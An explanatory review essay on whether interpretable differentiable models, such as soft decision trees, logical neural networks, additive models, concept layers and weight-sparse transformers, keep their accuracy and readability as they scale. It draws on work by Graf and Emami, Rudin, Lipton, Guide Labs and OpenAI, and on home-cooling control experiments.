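# Whether interpretable differentiable models scale to large, complex and uncertain systems

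## What interpretable differentiable models are, and what scaling means

An interpretable differentiable model learns by gradient descent, like an ordinary neural network, but its architecture lets a person read its parts as rules, named concepts, curves for single inputs or known equations. Graf and Emami (2024), in *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks*, tested two such models on cooling simulated houses. They asked whether the approach would scale to "large, complex, uncertain systems" but left the question open. The answer depends on what is scaled up and what must be preserved as it grows.

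### Slopes and edges

Training starts from a loss, a single number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the right ones. The model has adjustable numbers, its parameters, and each parameter has a slope: the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter moves a tiny bit. The gradient is the list of all these slopes. Gradient descent takes a small step against it, again and again:

new *w* = *w* − γ∇*L*(*w*)

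Here *w* is the list of parameters, *L* the loss, ∇*L* its gradient and γ the step size. Large models need derivatives because search without them can handle perhaps ten parameters, while search with them can handle millions or billions, according to a rough estimate in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, a Google DeepMind textbook (Blondel and Roulet, 2024).

A crisp rule has no useful gradient. For example, in the rule "if the room is warmer than 25 degrees, turn on the cooling", the threshold is the parameter to learn. Moving it to 25.01 changes neither the decisions nor the loss unless a recorded temperature lies between the two values. The slope of the loss is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the loss jumps, so the gradient doesn't show which way to move the threshold.

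The usual fix is a relaxation, which replaces the yes or no with a continuous value between 0 and 1. For a threshold, the standard choice is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function σ(*k*(*T* − *c*)), where *T* is the temperature, *c* the threshold and *k* the sharpness. With *k* = 1 and a room one degree too warm, the output is 0.73, so the cooling is 73 percent on. The output changes by about 0.2 per degree as the threshold moves, which is plenty to learn from. With *k* = 10, the output is 0.99995, which is practically a yes, but the slope is more than 400 times smaller. Right at the threshold, however, the slope is ten times steeper than with *k* = 1. Graf and Emami describe the same trade-off, in which a sharper sigmoid is closer to a real decision but makes training less stable.

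A soft if-else also takes more computation than a crisp one, because it runs both branches and blends the results instead of running only one. In a full decision tree ten levels deep, a crisp prediction takes ten tests, while a soft one takes all 1,023.

Logic can be made differentiable in the same way, by letting truth values range from 0 to 1. AND becomes *a* × *b*, OR becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*, and NOT becomes 1 − *a*. These formulas agree with ordinary logic at 0 and 1, but so do others that give different results in between. If "hot" has the truth value 0.7 and "power is cheap" has 0.6, then "hot AND cheap" is 0.42 by multiplication, 0.6 if AND means the smaller of the two, and 0.3 under a third convention, named after the logician Łukasiewicz. A person who reads only the word AND can't tell which of these the model computes. Rounding the trained values back to true and false removes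 the ambiguity but may reduce performance, a loss known as the discretization gap.

### The main families

Graf and Emami tested the family of models based on soft rules and logic. In a logical neural network, constraints on the weights force each unit to behave like an AND, OR or NOT gate on truth values between 0 and 1. A statement counts as true if its value is above a cutoff, false if it is below one minus that cutoff, and unknown in between. Their small example starts with the template "cold AND rainy" as a description of the day. Training on one cold, rainy day and one cold, dry day pushes the weight on "rainy" to zero, leaving the rule "cold". Differentiable decision trees are closely related. Each test in the tree is a sigmoid applied to a weighted sum of all the inputs, so even a single test is much harder to read than "warmer than 25".

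Additive models give every input a curve of its own and add up the results. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, write the prediction as

*y* = *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*_D(*x*_D) + *b*

where *D* is the number of inputs and *b* a constant. In a neural additive model each *f* is a small neural network with one input and one output. A forecast of a household's electricity use might add a curve for outdoor temperature to a curve for the hour of the day, and anyone can plot either and see what it contributes.

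A concept bottleneck is a layer of named concepts that a model's predictions must pass through. A cooling controller with a camera might first estimate "someone is home" and "sun on the windows", then set the cooling using only those estimates. A person can inspect the estimates, or overwrite one and see how the decision changes. The weakness of this design is concept leakage, where the value labeled "someone is home" also carries information that the name does not describe.

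In a weight-sparse network, training holds nearly all the connection weights at zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. This gives a person some chance of tracing the circuit, the part of the network responsible for one behaviour. The architecture does not specify what each unit stands for, so somebody still has to work that out. Sparse networks are therefore closer than the other families to post-hoc interpretation, which means explaining an ordinary network after training.

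In equations with learned parts, what is already known stays fixed and the rest is learned. In a toy example from Graf and Emami, the temperature falls by one unit per time step when the cooling is on and rises by a tenth of a unit when it is off. Only the rule for switching the cooling on and off is learned.

The most recent map of this territory covers language models only. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey for the ACL conference in computational linguistics, contrast post-hoc methods, which approximate a trained model from outside, with designs that put the transparency into the computation itself. They sort the designs under five principles:

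- functional transparency, where the form of the function is readable, as in additive models;
- concept alignment, the home of concept bottlenecks;
- representational decomposability, which keeps different meanings in separate parts of the model's internal state;
- explicit modularization, mostly networks that route each input to a few specialised "experts";
- latent sparsity induction, which includes weight-sparse transformers.

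This scheme has no separate heading for soft rules or known equations, but the same trade-offs appear under most of its headings. For example, the Backpack language model, one of the survey's cases of decomposability, stores several fixed "sense" vectors for each word and predicts from a weighted sum of them. Gao and colleagues note that this may fall short when senses interact in ways that a sum can't express, which is the same problem additive models have.

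### What can grow

The most obvious kind of growth is in size, with more variables, parameters and rules. The number of candidate rules rises much faster than the number of variables. An AND rule over *n* yes-or-no conditions can use each condition as it stands, negate it or leave it out, so there are 3ⁿ possible rules, which is 59,049 for ten conditions and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Graf and Emami warn that the space of rules can become intractable even for differentiable methods, which use gradient descent instead of listing the rules one by one.

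Complexity is a separate matter, and a model with two inputs can already have too much of it. Suppose the cooling should run only when the house is hot and someone is home. Any additive model obeys the identity

*y*(hot, home) = *y*(hot, empty) + *y*(cool, home) − *y*(cool, empty)

If the cooling stays off in the three cases on the right, all three terms are zero, so the case on the left is zero too and the cooling never runs. More data or training can't fix this, because the model needs an extra term that takes both inputs together. Depth is another form of complexity. When gates feed into gates, the training signal passed back through them is multiplied by each gate's slope, which never exceeds one quarter for a standard sigmoid. With weights of 1, ten gates in a row pass back less than a millionth of the signal. Long sequences of decisions are also hard for the reader to follow. A controller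 that acts once an hour makes 720 decisions in a 30-day month, and each one changes the temperature that the next one responds to, so somebody who understands the rule perfectly may still be unable to predict how the month will go.

Uncertain systems can have noisy measurements, hidden information or changing conditions. Missing information can distort a part of a model that is easy to read. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) gives the example of a linear model that predicts flu. Its weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or immune deficiency, but it is equally easy to read either way. Lipton also recounts a case in which a model gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital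 that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that produced the pattern.

### What has to survive

Performance is the easiest thing to check, by testing whether the model still predicts or controls about as well as an ordinary one. Training is a separate hurdle, since a design can work in principle but need too much compute in practice. The interpretability tax is the extra compute and lost performance that come with transparency, compared with an ordinary model. Most designs in the survey by Gao and colleagues, which runs to late 2025, had been tested only at small or moderate scale, though concept layers have since been used in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues warn that larger models use more memory and train less stably.

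Transparency is harder to define, partly because the term covers both readability and faithfulness. An explanation is readable if a person can follow it and faithful if it agrees with what the model computes.

Lipton distinguishes understanding a whole model, which means being able to work through every step of a prediction in reasonable time, from understanding each of its parts. A person may understand every part without being able to follow the whole. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently readable, and that a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. This view still shapes practice, as in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of readable models that caps the depth of its decision trees so that a person can follow them from top to bottom.

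Faithfulness is easily confused with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation sounds. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People who use it do better because they learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. User approval and better user performance therefore can't establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome when a judge relies on a prediction that someone will reoffend.

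They extend the warning to models that are readable by design, arguing that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same tests as any post-hoc explanation. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights the words it draws on. Some researchers took those weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that. They also want faithfulness graded by degree, since almost any method will fail a strict yes-or-no standard. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, researchers can only measure faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

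How much built-in semantics helps therefore varies by model family. An additive model sums the same curves that are plotted, so the plot describes its arithmetic exactly. A concept's name can misdescribe what the model computes because of leakage, and so can a crisp rule obtained by rounding the weights of a soft gate.

### Five inputs and five thousand

An additive model with five inputs fits on a page as five curves, plus ten heat maps if the designer allows a term for every pair of inputs. A patient reader could work out a prediction from these plots by hand.

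With 5,000 inputs, the formula is the same and every curve is still exact. But a reader who spent ten seconds on each curve would need nearly 14 hours to see them all, and would then have to keep 5,000 contributions in mind to see why they add up as they do. There are *D*(*D* − 1)/2 possible pairs of inputs, or about 12.5 million. Kishimoto and colleagues ran a model of this size on Gisette, a dataset for telling handwritten fours from nines, and also trained versions that select a limited number of inputs during training.

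| Model on Gisette | Curves to read | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, all inputs | 5,000 | 97.2% |
| Additive, selected inputs | 500 | 96.8% |
| Additive, selected inputs | 50 | 94.4% |
| Ordinary neural network | none | 97.3% |

Performance barely drops here, and the curves still describe the model's arithmetic exactly, but there are too many of them to read. Selecting a subset helps somewhat, but 500 curves are still a lot, and with 50 the error rate roughly doubles, from 2.9 to 5.6 percent. The computing demands depend on whether the model includes pairs of inputs. Training with only single-input curves slows down beyond about a thousand inputs, while the version with every pair would not run beyond about a hundred, even on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

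Gisette is an easy case for additive models, however. Plain logistic regression, which gives each input a single weight instead of a curve, scored 97.9 percent on it, higher than every other model in the table, so the task evidently doesn't need much interaction between inputs. Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing with 784 pixels each, is harder, and the additive model reached 86.3 percent on it against 91.0 for the ordinary network. A version with 500 curves and 500 pair terms closed about two thirds of that gap, reaching 89.5 percent, but interpreting it means reading 500 heat maps as well as the curves.

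## Four answers to the question

The additive model on Gisette stayed accurate and exact but became too long to read. Researchers disagree about whether interpretable models must become unreadable as they grow. Some expect a model of any size to stay transparent if it is trained to be. Others expect transparency only in small models and narrow tasks. A third group expects it to fail altogether as systems grow. A fourth thinks built-in semantics is unnecessary, because people can learn to read ordinary networks after training.

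### Building transparency into training

Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling-8B, gives the most optimistic answer, writing in *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) that opacity "is not a law of nature". It argues that the loss in ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so nothing pushes a network's internal states toward units that a person would recognise. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that opacity comes from the training recipe and that a different recipe can avoid it.

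The recipe labels the training text with a fixed library of more than 33,000 concepts, from broad ones such as sports to fine ones such as ranked-choice ballot counting. A concept layer sits just before the output and trains together with the rest of the network. The score that the model gives to a candidate word *y* is then a sum:

score(*y*) = φ₁(*y*) + φ₂(*y*) + … + φₙ(*y*) + ρ(*y*)

Each φ is the contribution of one concept, and ρ is the remainder that no concept accounts for. For example, the word "vote" might get 2.1 points from "state elections", 0.6 from "ballot counting" and 0.3 from the remainder, for a total of 3.0.

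Guide Labs expects its own models to become easier to interpret as they grow, whereas people usually expect larger networks to be harder to interpret because they pack more features into overlapping parts of their internal state. The company's concept library stays the same size as the model grows, so a larger internal state has more room to keep the concepts apart, and more training text makes each concept's meaning clearer. In the company's experiments, the interpretability tax (the performance lost by making a model interpretable) was small and stayed constant as compute increased.

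Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of transparency has limits. They call a model inherently interpretable only with respect to particular questions, such as which concepts raised a word's score, and don't claim that people can understand the whole network. The layers that detect "state elections" in a text may be as opaque as those in any other model. A more capable model may also use ideas missing from the library. These would have to go into the remainder or into extra concepts that the model discovers during training, which somebody then has to name.

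### Rudin's argument from many good models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that a model must trade off accuracy against interpretability. Her claim is strongest for structured data, which here means tables whose columns are already interpretable, such as age or number of arrests.

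Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors that US courts use to judge whether someone will be arrested again. The CORELS algorithm found three rules that do about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Using fewer factors also leaves less room for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

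Transparency can improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, switching algorithms on a fixed dataset changed performance by at most 1 percent. Interpreting the results helped the team find problems in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved performance significantly.

To explain why accurate, readable models might exist in so many fields, Rudin turns to the Rashomon set, named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For a given dataset, it is the set of all models that are nearly as good as the best one:

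*R*(ε) = { *f* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(best) + ε }

Here *f* is a model, *L* its loss and ε the acceptable drop in accuracy. A finite dataset can't single out one correct model, so many models with different forms may fit it about equally well. Very different algorithms often reach similar accuracy on the same data, which Rudin takes as a sign of this. If the set of such models is large and varied, some of them are probably close to simple functions, which are then in the set too.

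The argument depends on the size of the Rashomon set. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in a million is readable. A Rashomon set of 1,000 models probably contains no readable one, but a set of 10 million should contain about ten. This assumes that readable models are as likely to be accurate as the rest, which is false for a task that needs a complicated function. Rudin expects uncertainty in the data to enlarge the set, and a later theorem confirmed this for some kinds of noise. Recidivism may therefore be a favourable case, since the data omit much of what determines whether someone is arrested again.

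A readable model can also exist without anyone being able to find it. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Finding the best rules is very hard in general, but CORELS did it for the Florida data in under a minute because its designers had proved theorems that rule out most of the candidates. CORELS uses discrete search rather than gradient descent, so this result is weak evidence about whether a differentiable model would have found the same three rules. Rudin's example from computer vision is more relevant. A network trained to recognise birds compares parts of a photo with typical parts it has learned, such as the head of a blue jay, and is about as accurate as the ordinary network it is based on.

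### Small models as specimens

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, agree that training can produce transparency, but they expect such models to stay small because they take so much compute. They estimate that a weight-sparse language model needs 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an ordinary model with the same ability. Better software could lower this, but they doubt it will ever eliminate the gap, because chips are fastest when they multiply full blocks of numbers and a sparse network's few remaining weights are scattered. They conclude that nobody will train a readable frontier model this way.

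Gao and colleagues still propose building a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. If sparse and ordinary networks learn similar circuits, people could work out a circuit in a sparse model and then know what to look for in a large ordinary one, much as biologists study fruit flies to learn about more complex animals.

One of their experiments gives some support to this hope. A circuit in a sparse model decides whether a list in Python code needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realized that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did make mistakes on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability did too, as expected if they use a similar circuit, although a different mechanism could also fail on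 long inputs.

Researchers could also connect a sparse model to an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues train "bridges" that translate between the internal states of the two. A researcher can then change a readable part of the sparse model and carry the change over to the ordinary one. To save compute, they suggest doing this only for a narrow kind of behaviour that matters for safety, such as deception or refusing requests.

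Sparse models are also useful for developing interpretability methods. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests explanations of single weights and finds that they work for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones. The hope is to apply such methods to ordinary models once somebody finds a suitable way to divide up their parameters.

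OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the work "a very ambitious bet" and names two possible ways around the large amount of compute it requires: extracting sparse circuits from existing networks and finding more efficient ways to train for interpretability.

### Why transparency might fail with growth

The pessimistic answer is that training may be unable to find large sets of readable rules, and that even if it finds them, people may be unable to read sets that large.

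Lipton supplies most of the argument about reading. He calls understanding a whole model simulatability and understanding each of its parts decomposability. His third kind of transparency, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning method, for example whether there is a proof that training always reaches the same solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* still sorts models by these three kinds.

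Each of these is harder to satisfy as a model grows. People can disagree about how long someone may reasonably take to work through a whole model, but human limits keep the plausible answers within a few orders of magnitude. At one rule per second, a person can check 60 rules in a minute and about 600,000 in a week without sleep, while large models have billions of parameters. Decision trees may avoid this problem, because a single prediction uses only one path, however large the tree. Rudin similarly defends logical models, which can be large overall and still give short explanations. A differentiable tree runs every branch, so it loses this advantage until somebody rounds it to crisp rules.

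A simple model can become less decomposable when it has to perform as well as a complicated one. Lipton notes that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match deep networks. A controller might have a single, easily read weight on an input that is hard to interpret, such as "three-hour temperature trend times forecast price, adjusted for humidity". On algorithmic transparency, training a linear model is proven to reach a unique solution, but there is generally no such proof for a soft tree trained by gradient descent, however readable its rules are.

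Lipton also sees a conflict between demands for transparency and the aims of AI. He notes that some arguments against opaque models would rule out every system that matches or surpasses people on complex tasks. If a person must be able to follow every step, the model can only do what a person can follow. He doesn't reject transparency on these grounds, but he wants people to have a good reason before they give up predictive power for it.

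Graf and Emami raise the worry about training as an open question. They found soft decision trees hard to train on the cooling task, and they write that this "suggests (but by no means proves)" trouble with large rule sets. Their logical neural networks did better, with weights that almost always settled at 0 or 1 and so produced crisp rules. But the tests were easy. In one, the training data covered every combination of true and false without noise, and in the other the best policy was itself a crisp rule. They consider it far from settled whether the weights would also settle at 0 or 1 with noisy and incomplete data.

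They also ask whether rules are the right form for complicated problems, since a rule set has to list its if-then conditions, while a large neural network can approximate an unlimited number of them. But they suggest that language models could propose candidate rules, so the learning method wouldn't have to start with every possible one. They also mention borrowing from integer programming, which uses a relaxed solution only as a bound while a separate search looks for a valid discrete one. They do not claim to have proved that the approach fails.

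A deeper worry is that a system may have no short description. Gao and colleagues concede that capable language models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". A telephone directory is similar, since no short rule produces all the numbers in it. If much of a system's ability consists of a huge number of small, unrelated facts and exceptions, any complete description of the system will be long, whatever its architecture.

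A possible reply is that useful descriptions don't have to be complete. Nobody tracks every molecule in a gas, because temperature and pressure are enough for most purposes. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for neural networks, using renormalisation, the method physicists use to move from a fine description to a coarser one. It aims to put a limit on how much the discarded detail could matter. This is only a research agenda so far, and it isn't clear that neural networks separate into levels as neatly as gases do.

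### Reading ordinary networks afterwards

If people can understand an ordinary network after training, there is little reason to build one with built-in semantics. Lipton points out that post-hoc interpretation does not affect predictive performance, and that it is the only way people can explain themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes that researchers can understand AI systems "before models reach an overwhelming level of power".

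For years the main obstacle was that single neurons seemed to do several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to cars seen from the front. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. Researchers would then have to untangle the network before they could read it, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes the internal state as a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence. He blames fixable faults in the early model's architecture and weak tools for studying it, and reports that most neurons are understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters. He calls this a working hypothesis.

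Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example of such a misreading. One neuron in a language model from Meta is active in a text about password cracking and in another about the Bible, which seem unrelated. In both cases it raises the score of the word "John", because the software is called John the Ripper and the gospel is John's. The neuron makes sense when one considers its effect on the output as well as what activates it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise describe neurons by their roles in circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, so the extra network may be unnecessary.

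Whether this is good enough depends on the purpose. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Anthropic's interpretability team has become less ambitious. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim used to be a full account of how networks work, and that it now concentrates on uses such as monitoring models and finding the causes of bad behaviour. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate problems before anyone had seen them, which is a much higher standard.

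This camp and Guide Labs overlap somewhat. Goodfire, where Cammarata works, also wants to use interpretability to shape training. But its approach, *intentional design*, rules out writing networks by hand or building human rules of thumb into them.

Madsen and colleagues reply that a model never trained to support an explanation need not have one. They require two things of a faithful explanation. It must predict what happens when somebody intervenes in the model:

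|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where Δ is the actual change in a word's score, Δ̂ the change that the explanation predicts and ξ the error allowed. The intervention must also be of a kind that the model met in training.

Common post-hoc tools can fail on either count. A probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal states, might recover the season from a cooling controller even though the controller never uses that information. Blanking out a word to see whether it mattered may only show how the model reacts to a strange input, unless the model was trained on text with blanked-out words. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same network from different random starting points find different features. Rudin adds that a separate explanation can match a model's outputs for the wrong reasons. If race is correlated with age and criminal history, a rule based on race may imitate a model that uses only age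 and criminal history.

Equally accurate networks can also give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. The abundance of good models makes Rudin hopeful, but for Madsen and colleagues it means that a post-hoc explanation may depend on which network training happened to produce. Their own models all share a concept library and an additive form, although two of them could still rely on different concepts.

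The reply is strongest against tools that people add to a network from outside. It is weaker against work on neurons, because a neuron is already part of the computation and a researcher can switch it off to test a description of it. For Cammarata and the others, the remaining questions are whether the descriptions are accurate and how much of the model's behaviour they cover. Guide Labs has to answer the same questions about its own concepts.

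### The points in dispute

Six disagreements separate these positions, and evidence could shift each of them.

The learnability question is whether gradient descent can find good rules when there are thousands of possible conditions. Graf and Emami's doubts would be much weaker if a large soft rule set, trained on noisy data, performed as well after rounding as before. If exact search found good rules where gradient descent failed, Rudin would be right that readable models exist, but the sceptics' doubts about differentiable ones would also be justified.

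Computability matters most for models that combine rules with probabilities. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion possible combinations, and exact reasoning may have to account for all of them. A method that handled thousands of variables without changing what the rules mean would be strong evidence against the pessimists' view. Their view would be stronger if only crude approximations could run at that size, because the written rules would no longer describe what the program computes.

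Guide Labs and OpenAI's researchers could both be right about how much compute their own models need, because they constrain different things. Guide Labs' concept layer shapes one stage near the output, while OpenAI's weight sparsity restricts every connection. Guide Labs' case would weaken if its fixed offset started to grow in models well beyond 8 billion parameters. If researchers learned to train sparse models with twice the ordinary compute instead of hundreds of times as much, the main reason for keeping them small would disappear.

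The best test of an explanation's faithfulness is to use it to predict the effect of an intervention, then carry out the intervention. If descriptions of ordinary neurons passed this test as often as built-in concepts, including on unfamiliar inputs, the case for built-in semantics would be weak. Concept leakage that got worse with model size would weaken Guide Labs' case in particular, since the company expects its concepts to become cleaner as models grow.

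Readability depends on whether anyone can use thousands of parts to predict what a model will do next. If people could do this with the help of AI tools, Lipton's objection would matter less in practice, even though no person could work through the whole model. But tools that can read thousands of built-in rules may also be able to read ordinary neurons, which would mainly help those who want to interpret models without changing how they are trained. However, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that larger ordinary models need more neurons for each word, even though these are a smaller share of the total.

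Uncertainty could support either side, depending on its source. By Rudin's argument, simple models should catch up with complicated ones as random noise increases, because no model can predict the noise. Hidden information and changing conditions may have the opposite effect, because a controller then has to remember the past or adapt, which takes more rules. If readable models lost more performance than ordinary ones under those conditions, that would be the pessimists' strongest evidence, and it would come from the systems Graf and Emami asked about.

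## Can readable rules be learned by gradient descent as rule sets grow?

Gradient descent can learn a few clean rules and train circuits of millions of logic gates that stay accurate after rounding. But the rule sets people can read are still small. Soft decision trees are hard to train and often lose much of their accuracy when rounded. The big circuits mostly classify images, so their gates combine pixels instead of named conditions, and a person can know what every gate does without understanding the circuit.

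### How soft trees and logical gates compute

An input to a differentiable decision tree goes down every branch at once, and each branch gets a share of it. In the version that Graf and Emami use, the share that reaches node *i* is

*p*ᵢ(*x*) = σ(γᵢ(*w*ᵢ · *x* − *c*ᵢ)) × *p*_parent(*x*)

where *w*ᵢ · *x* is a weighted sum of all the inputs, *c*ᵢ the threshold and γᵢ the sharpness of the sigmoid. The share at the top of the tree is 1, so the share at a leaf is the product of all the sigmoids on the way down.

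Products like this shrink quickly with depth. If every test on a path sends 90 percent of its input along that path, a leaf at depth 2 gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the original input. A leaf at depth 10 gets about 0.35, and the other 1,023 leaves share the rest. Someone who reads only the likeliest path through the deeper tree therefore sees a rule that accounts for only about a third of the output.

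Sharper sigmoids would solve this, but they make training much harder. The slope of a sigmoid with sharpness γ is γσ(1 − σ). With a sharpness of 50, the slope is 12.5 at the threshold and about 0.002 at a distance of 0.2, so an example at the threshold moves it more than 5,000 times as much as an example 0.2 away. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from small random samples of the data, so with sigmoids this sharp, the estimate depends almost entirely on whether a sample includes an example close to the threshold.

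A gate in a logical neural network also applies a threshold-like function *f* to a weighted sum, giving *y* = *f*(*w* · *x* − θ). What makes it an AND or an OR is a set of constraints on the weights *w* and the bias θ. If α is the cutoff above which a value counts as true, and Σ*w* is the sum of the weights, the constraints are:

| Gate | Requirement | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| AND | One false input makes the output false | Σ*w* − *w*ᵢα − θ ≤ *f*⁻¹(1 − α), for every input *i* |
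| AND | All inputs true make the output true | αΣ*w* − θ ≥ *f*⁻¹(α) |
| OR | One true input makes the output true | *w*ᵢα − θ ≥ *f*⁻¹(α), for every input *i* |
| OR | All inputs false make the output false | (1 − α)Σ*w* − θ ≤ *f*⁻¹(1 − α) |

For example, in a two-input AND gate where *f* is a sigmoid and the cutoff is 0.8, weights of 7 and a bias of 9.8 satisfy both constraints. If both inputs are 0.8, the lowest value that counts as true, the sum is 7 × 1.6 − 9.8 = 1.4 and the output is 0.80, which counts as true. If one input is fully true and the other is 0.2, the sum is −1.4 and the output is 0.20, which counts as false.

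The two AND constraints become harder to satisfy together as a gate gets more inputs. With *n* inputs they require a cutoff above *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.67 for two inputs, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. A large AND gate therefore works only on truth values that are already close to 0 or 1. The first constraint also rules out a weight of zero, because an input with zero weight can't make the output false. A gate can learn to ignore an input only if training drops the constraint for that input.

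### Three tests on cooling and heating

Graf and Emami ran their most realistic test in a simulator of home energy use from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Power cost ten times as much between noon and 6 pm as at other times, and a controller had to keep the bill low without letting the house get uncomfortable. They compared a soft tree with an ordinary neural network, both of which learned by trial and error, and with a rule that they wrote by hand:

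- if power is expensive now, set the thermostat to 30 °C, which in effect turns the cooling off;
- if power will be expensive soon, set it to 15 °C, to cool the house in advance;
- otherwise, set it to 20 °C.

The tree and the network were trained on June data, and the rule's temperatures were tuned on the same month. All three were then tested unchanged on nine other months. The hand-written rule did best overall. The tree matched the rule in June only when it was initialized as a copy of the rule, and not always then. With a large learning rate, or settings that encouraged more exploration, the tree diverged from the rule almost immediately and did no better than one initialized randomly.

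The rule did badly in cool months, when it cooled a house that didn't need it. A person would fix this by adding "don't cool in advance if it's cold outside", but Graf and Emami point out that such patches become unmanageable in more complicated situations, which is the reason for learning rules from data.

It's hard to say how much of this result is due to the type of model, because the controllers had different inputs. The rule used two variables, the current and future price of power. The tree had those plus the indoor and outdoor temperature. The ordinary network had all 26 of the simulator's variables, many of them probably irrelevant. It did no better than the tree, but it had to learn which inputs were useful, while people had already chosen the tree's four. A fair comparison would give every controller the same inputs.

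Graf and Emami suspect that the learning algorithm also made the tree harder to train, because it required a continuous action and so the tree had to average the actions at its leaves. If half of the input goes to a leaf for 15 °C and half to a leaf for 30 °C, the thermostat is set to 22.5 °C, which matches neither leaf. Trees that began as copies of the rule usually stayed close enough to it for rounding to work, but those with random starts did not. Adding a penalty for weights other than 0 and 1 helped only sometimes.

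The logical neural networks did much better, though on toy problems. In one, a house has a switch whose effect is unknown. Graf and Emami simulated pulling it for every combination of cold or warm and "red" or not red, where "red" is a meaningless label. The network learned that pulling the switch makes a cold house no longer cold and otherwise has no effect. They passed this rule to a classical planner, a program that searches for a series of actions leading to a goal, and it returned the obvious plan of pulling the switch.

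The other toy problem was a cooling task in which the gradient passed through the simulation. Training began with the template "(hot AND power is cheap) OR (fake 1 AND fake 2)", where the fake conditions had random truth values, and ended with "hot AND power is cheap". The sigmoids started smooth and became sharper after each episode, so the early steps had useful gradients and the final rule was close to a yes-or-no decision.

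In both toy problems the weights settled at 0 or 1, and the data may explain why. In the switch problem, every cold, red day has a counterpart that is cold and not red, and the switch does the same thing on both. Any weight on "red" makes the fit worse, so the best value is exactly zero. If every cold day in the data had also been red, "cold", "red" and an even mixture would fit equally well, and nothing would push the weights to 0 or 1. Noise can also leave weights between 0 and 1. If one label in ten is wrong, the best prediction is 90 percent rather than certainty, and in-between weights may be the easiest way to produce it.

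Complete data also becomes impossible to collect as the number of conditions grows. Two yes-or-no conditions take four simulator runs, while 26 would take about 67 million. Even complete data doesn't necessarily make logical models more accurate than ordinary networks. In *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026), a model with a circuit structure learned from full truth tables, but ordinary networks of matching size got slightly more of the tables entirely right.

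### What rounding loses

A soft model computes with fractional values that don't occur in its crisp version. Suppose a gate is 60 percent AND and 40 percent OR, and its inputs are 1 and 0. AND gives 0 and OR gives 1, so the soft gate outputs 0.4. Rounding turns the gate into a plain AND, which outputs 0. The next gate was trained with an input of 0.4 but now receives 0, so its own output may change too. These changes can build up from layer to layer and widen the discretization gap.

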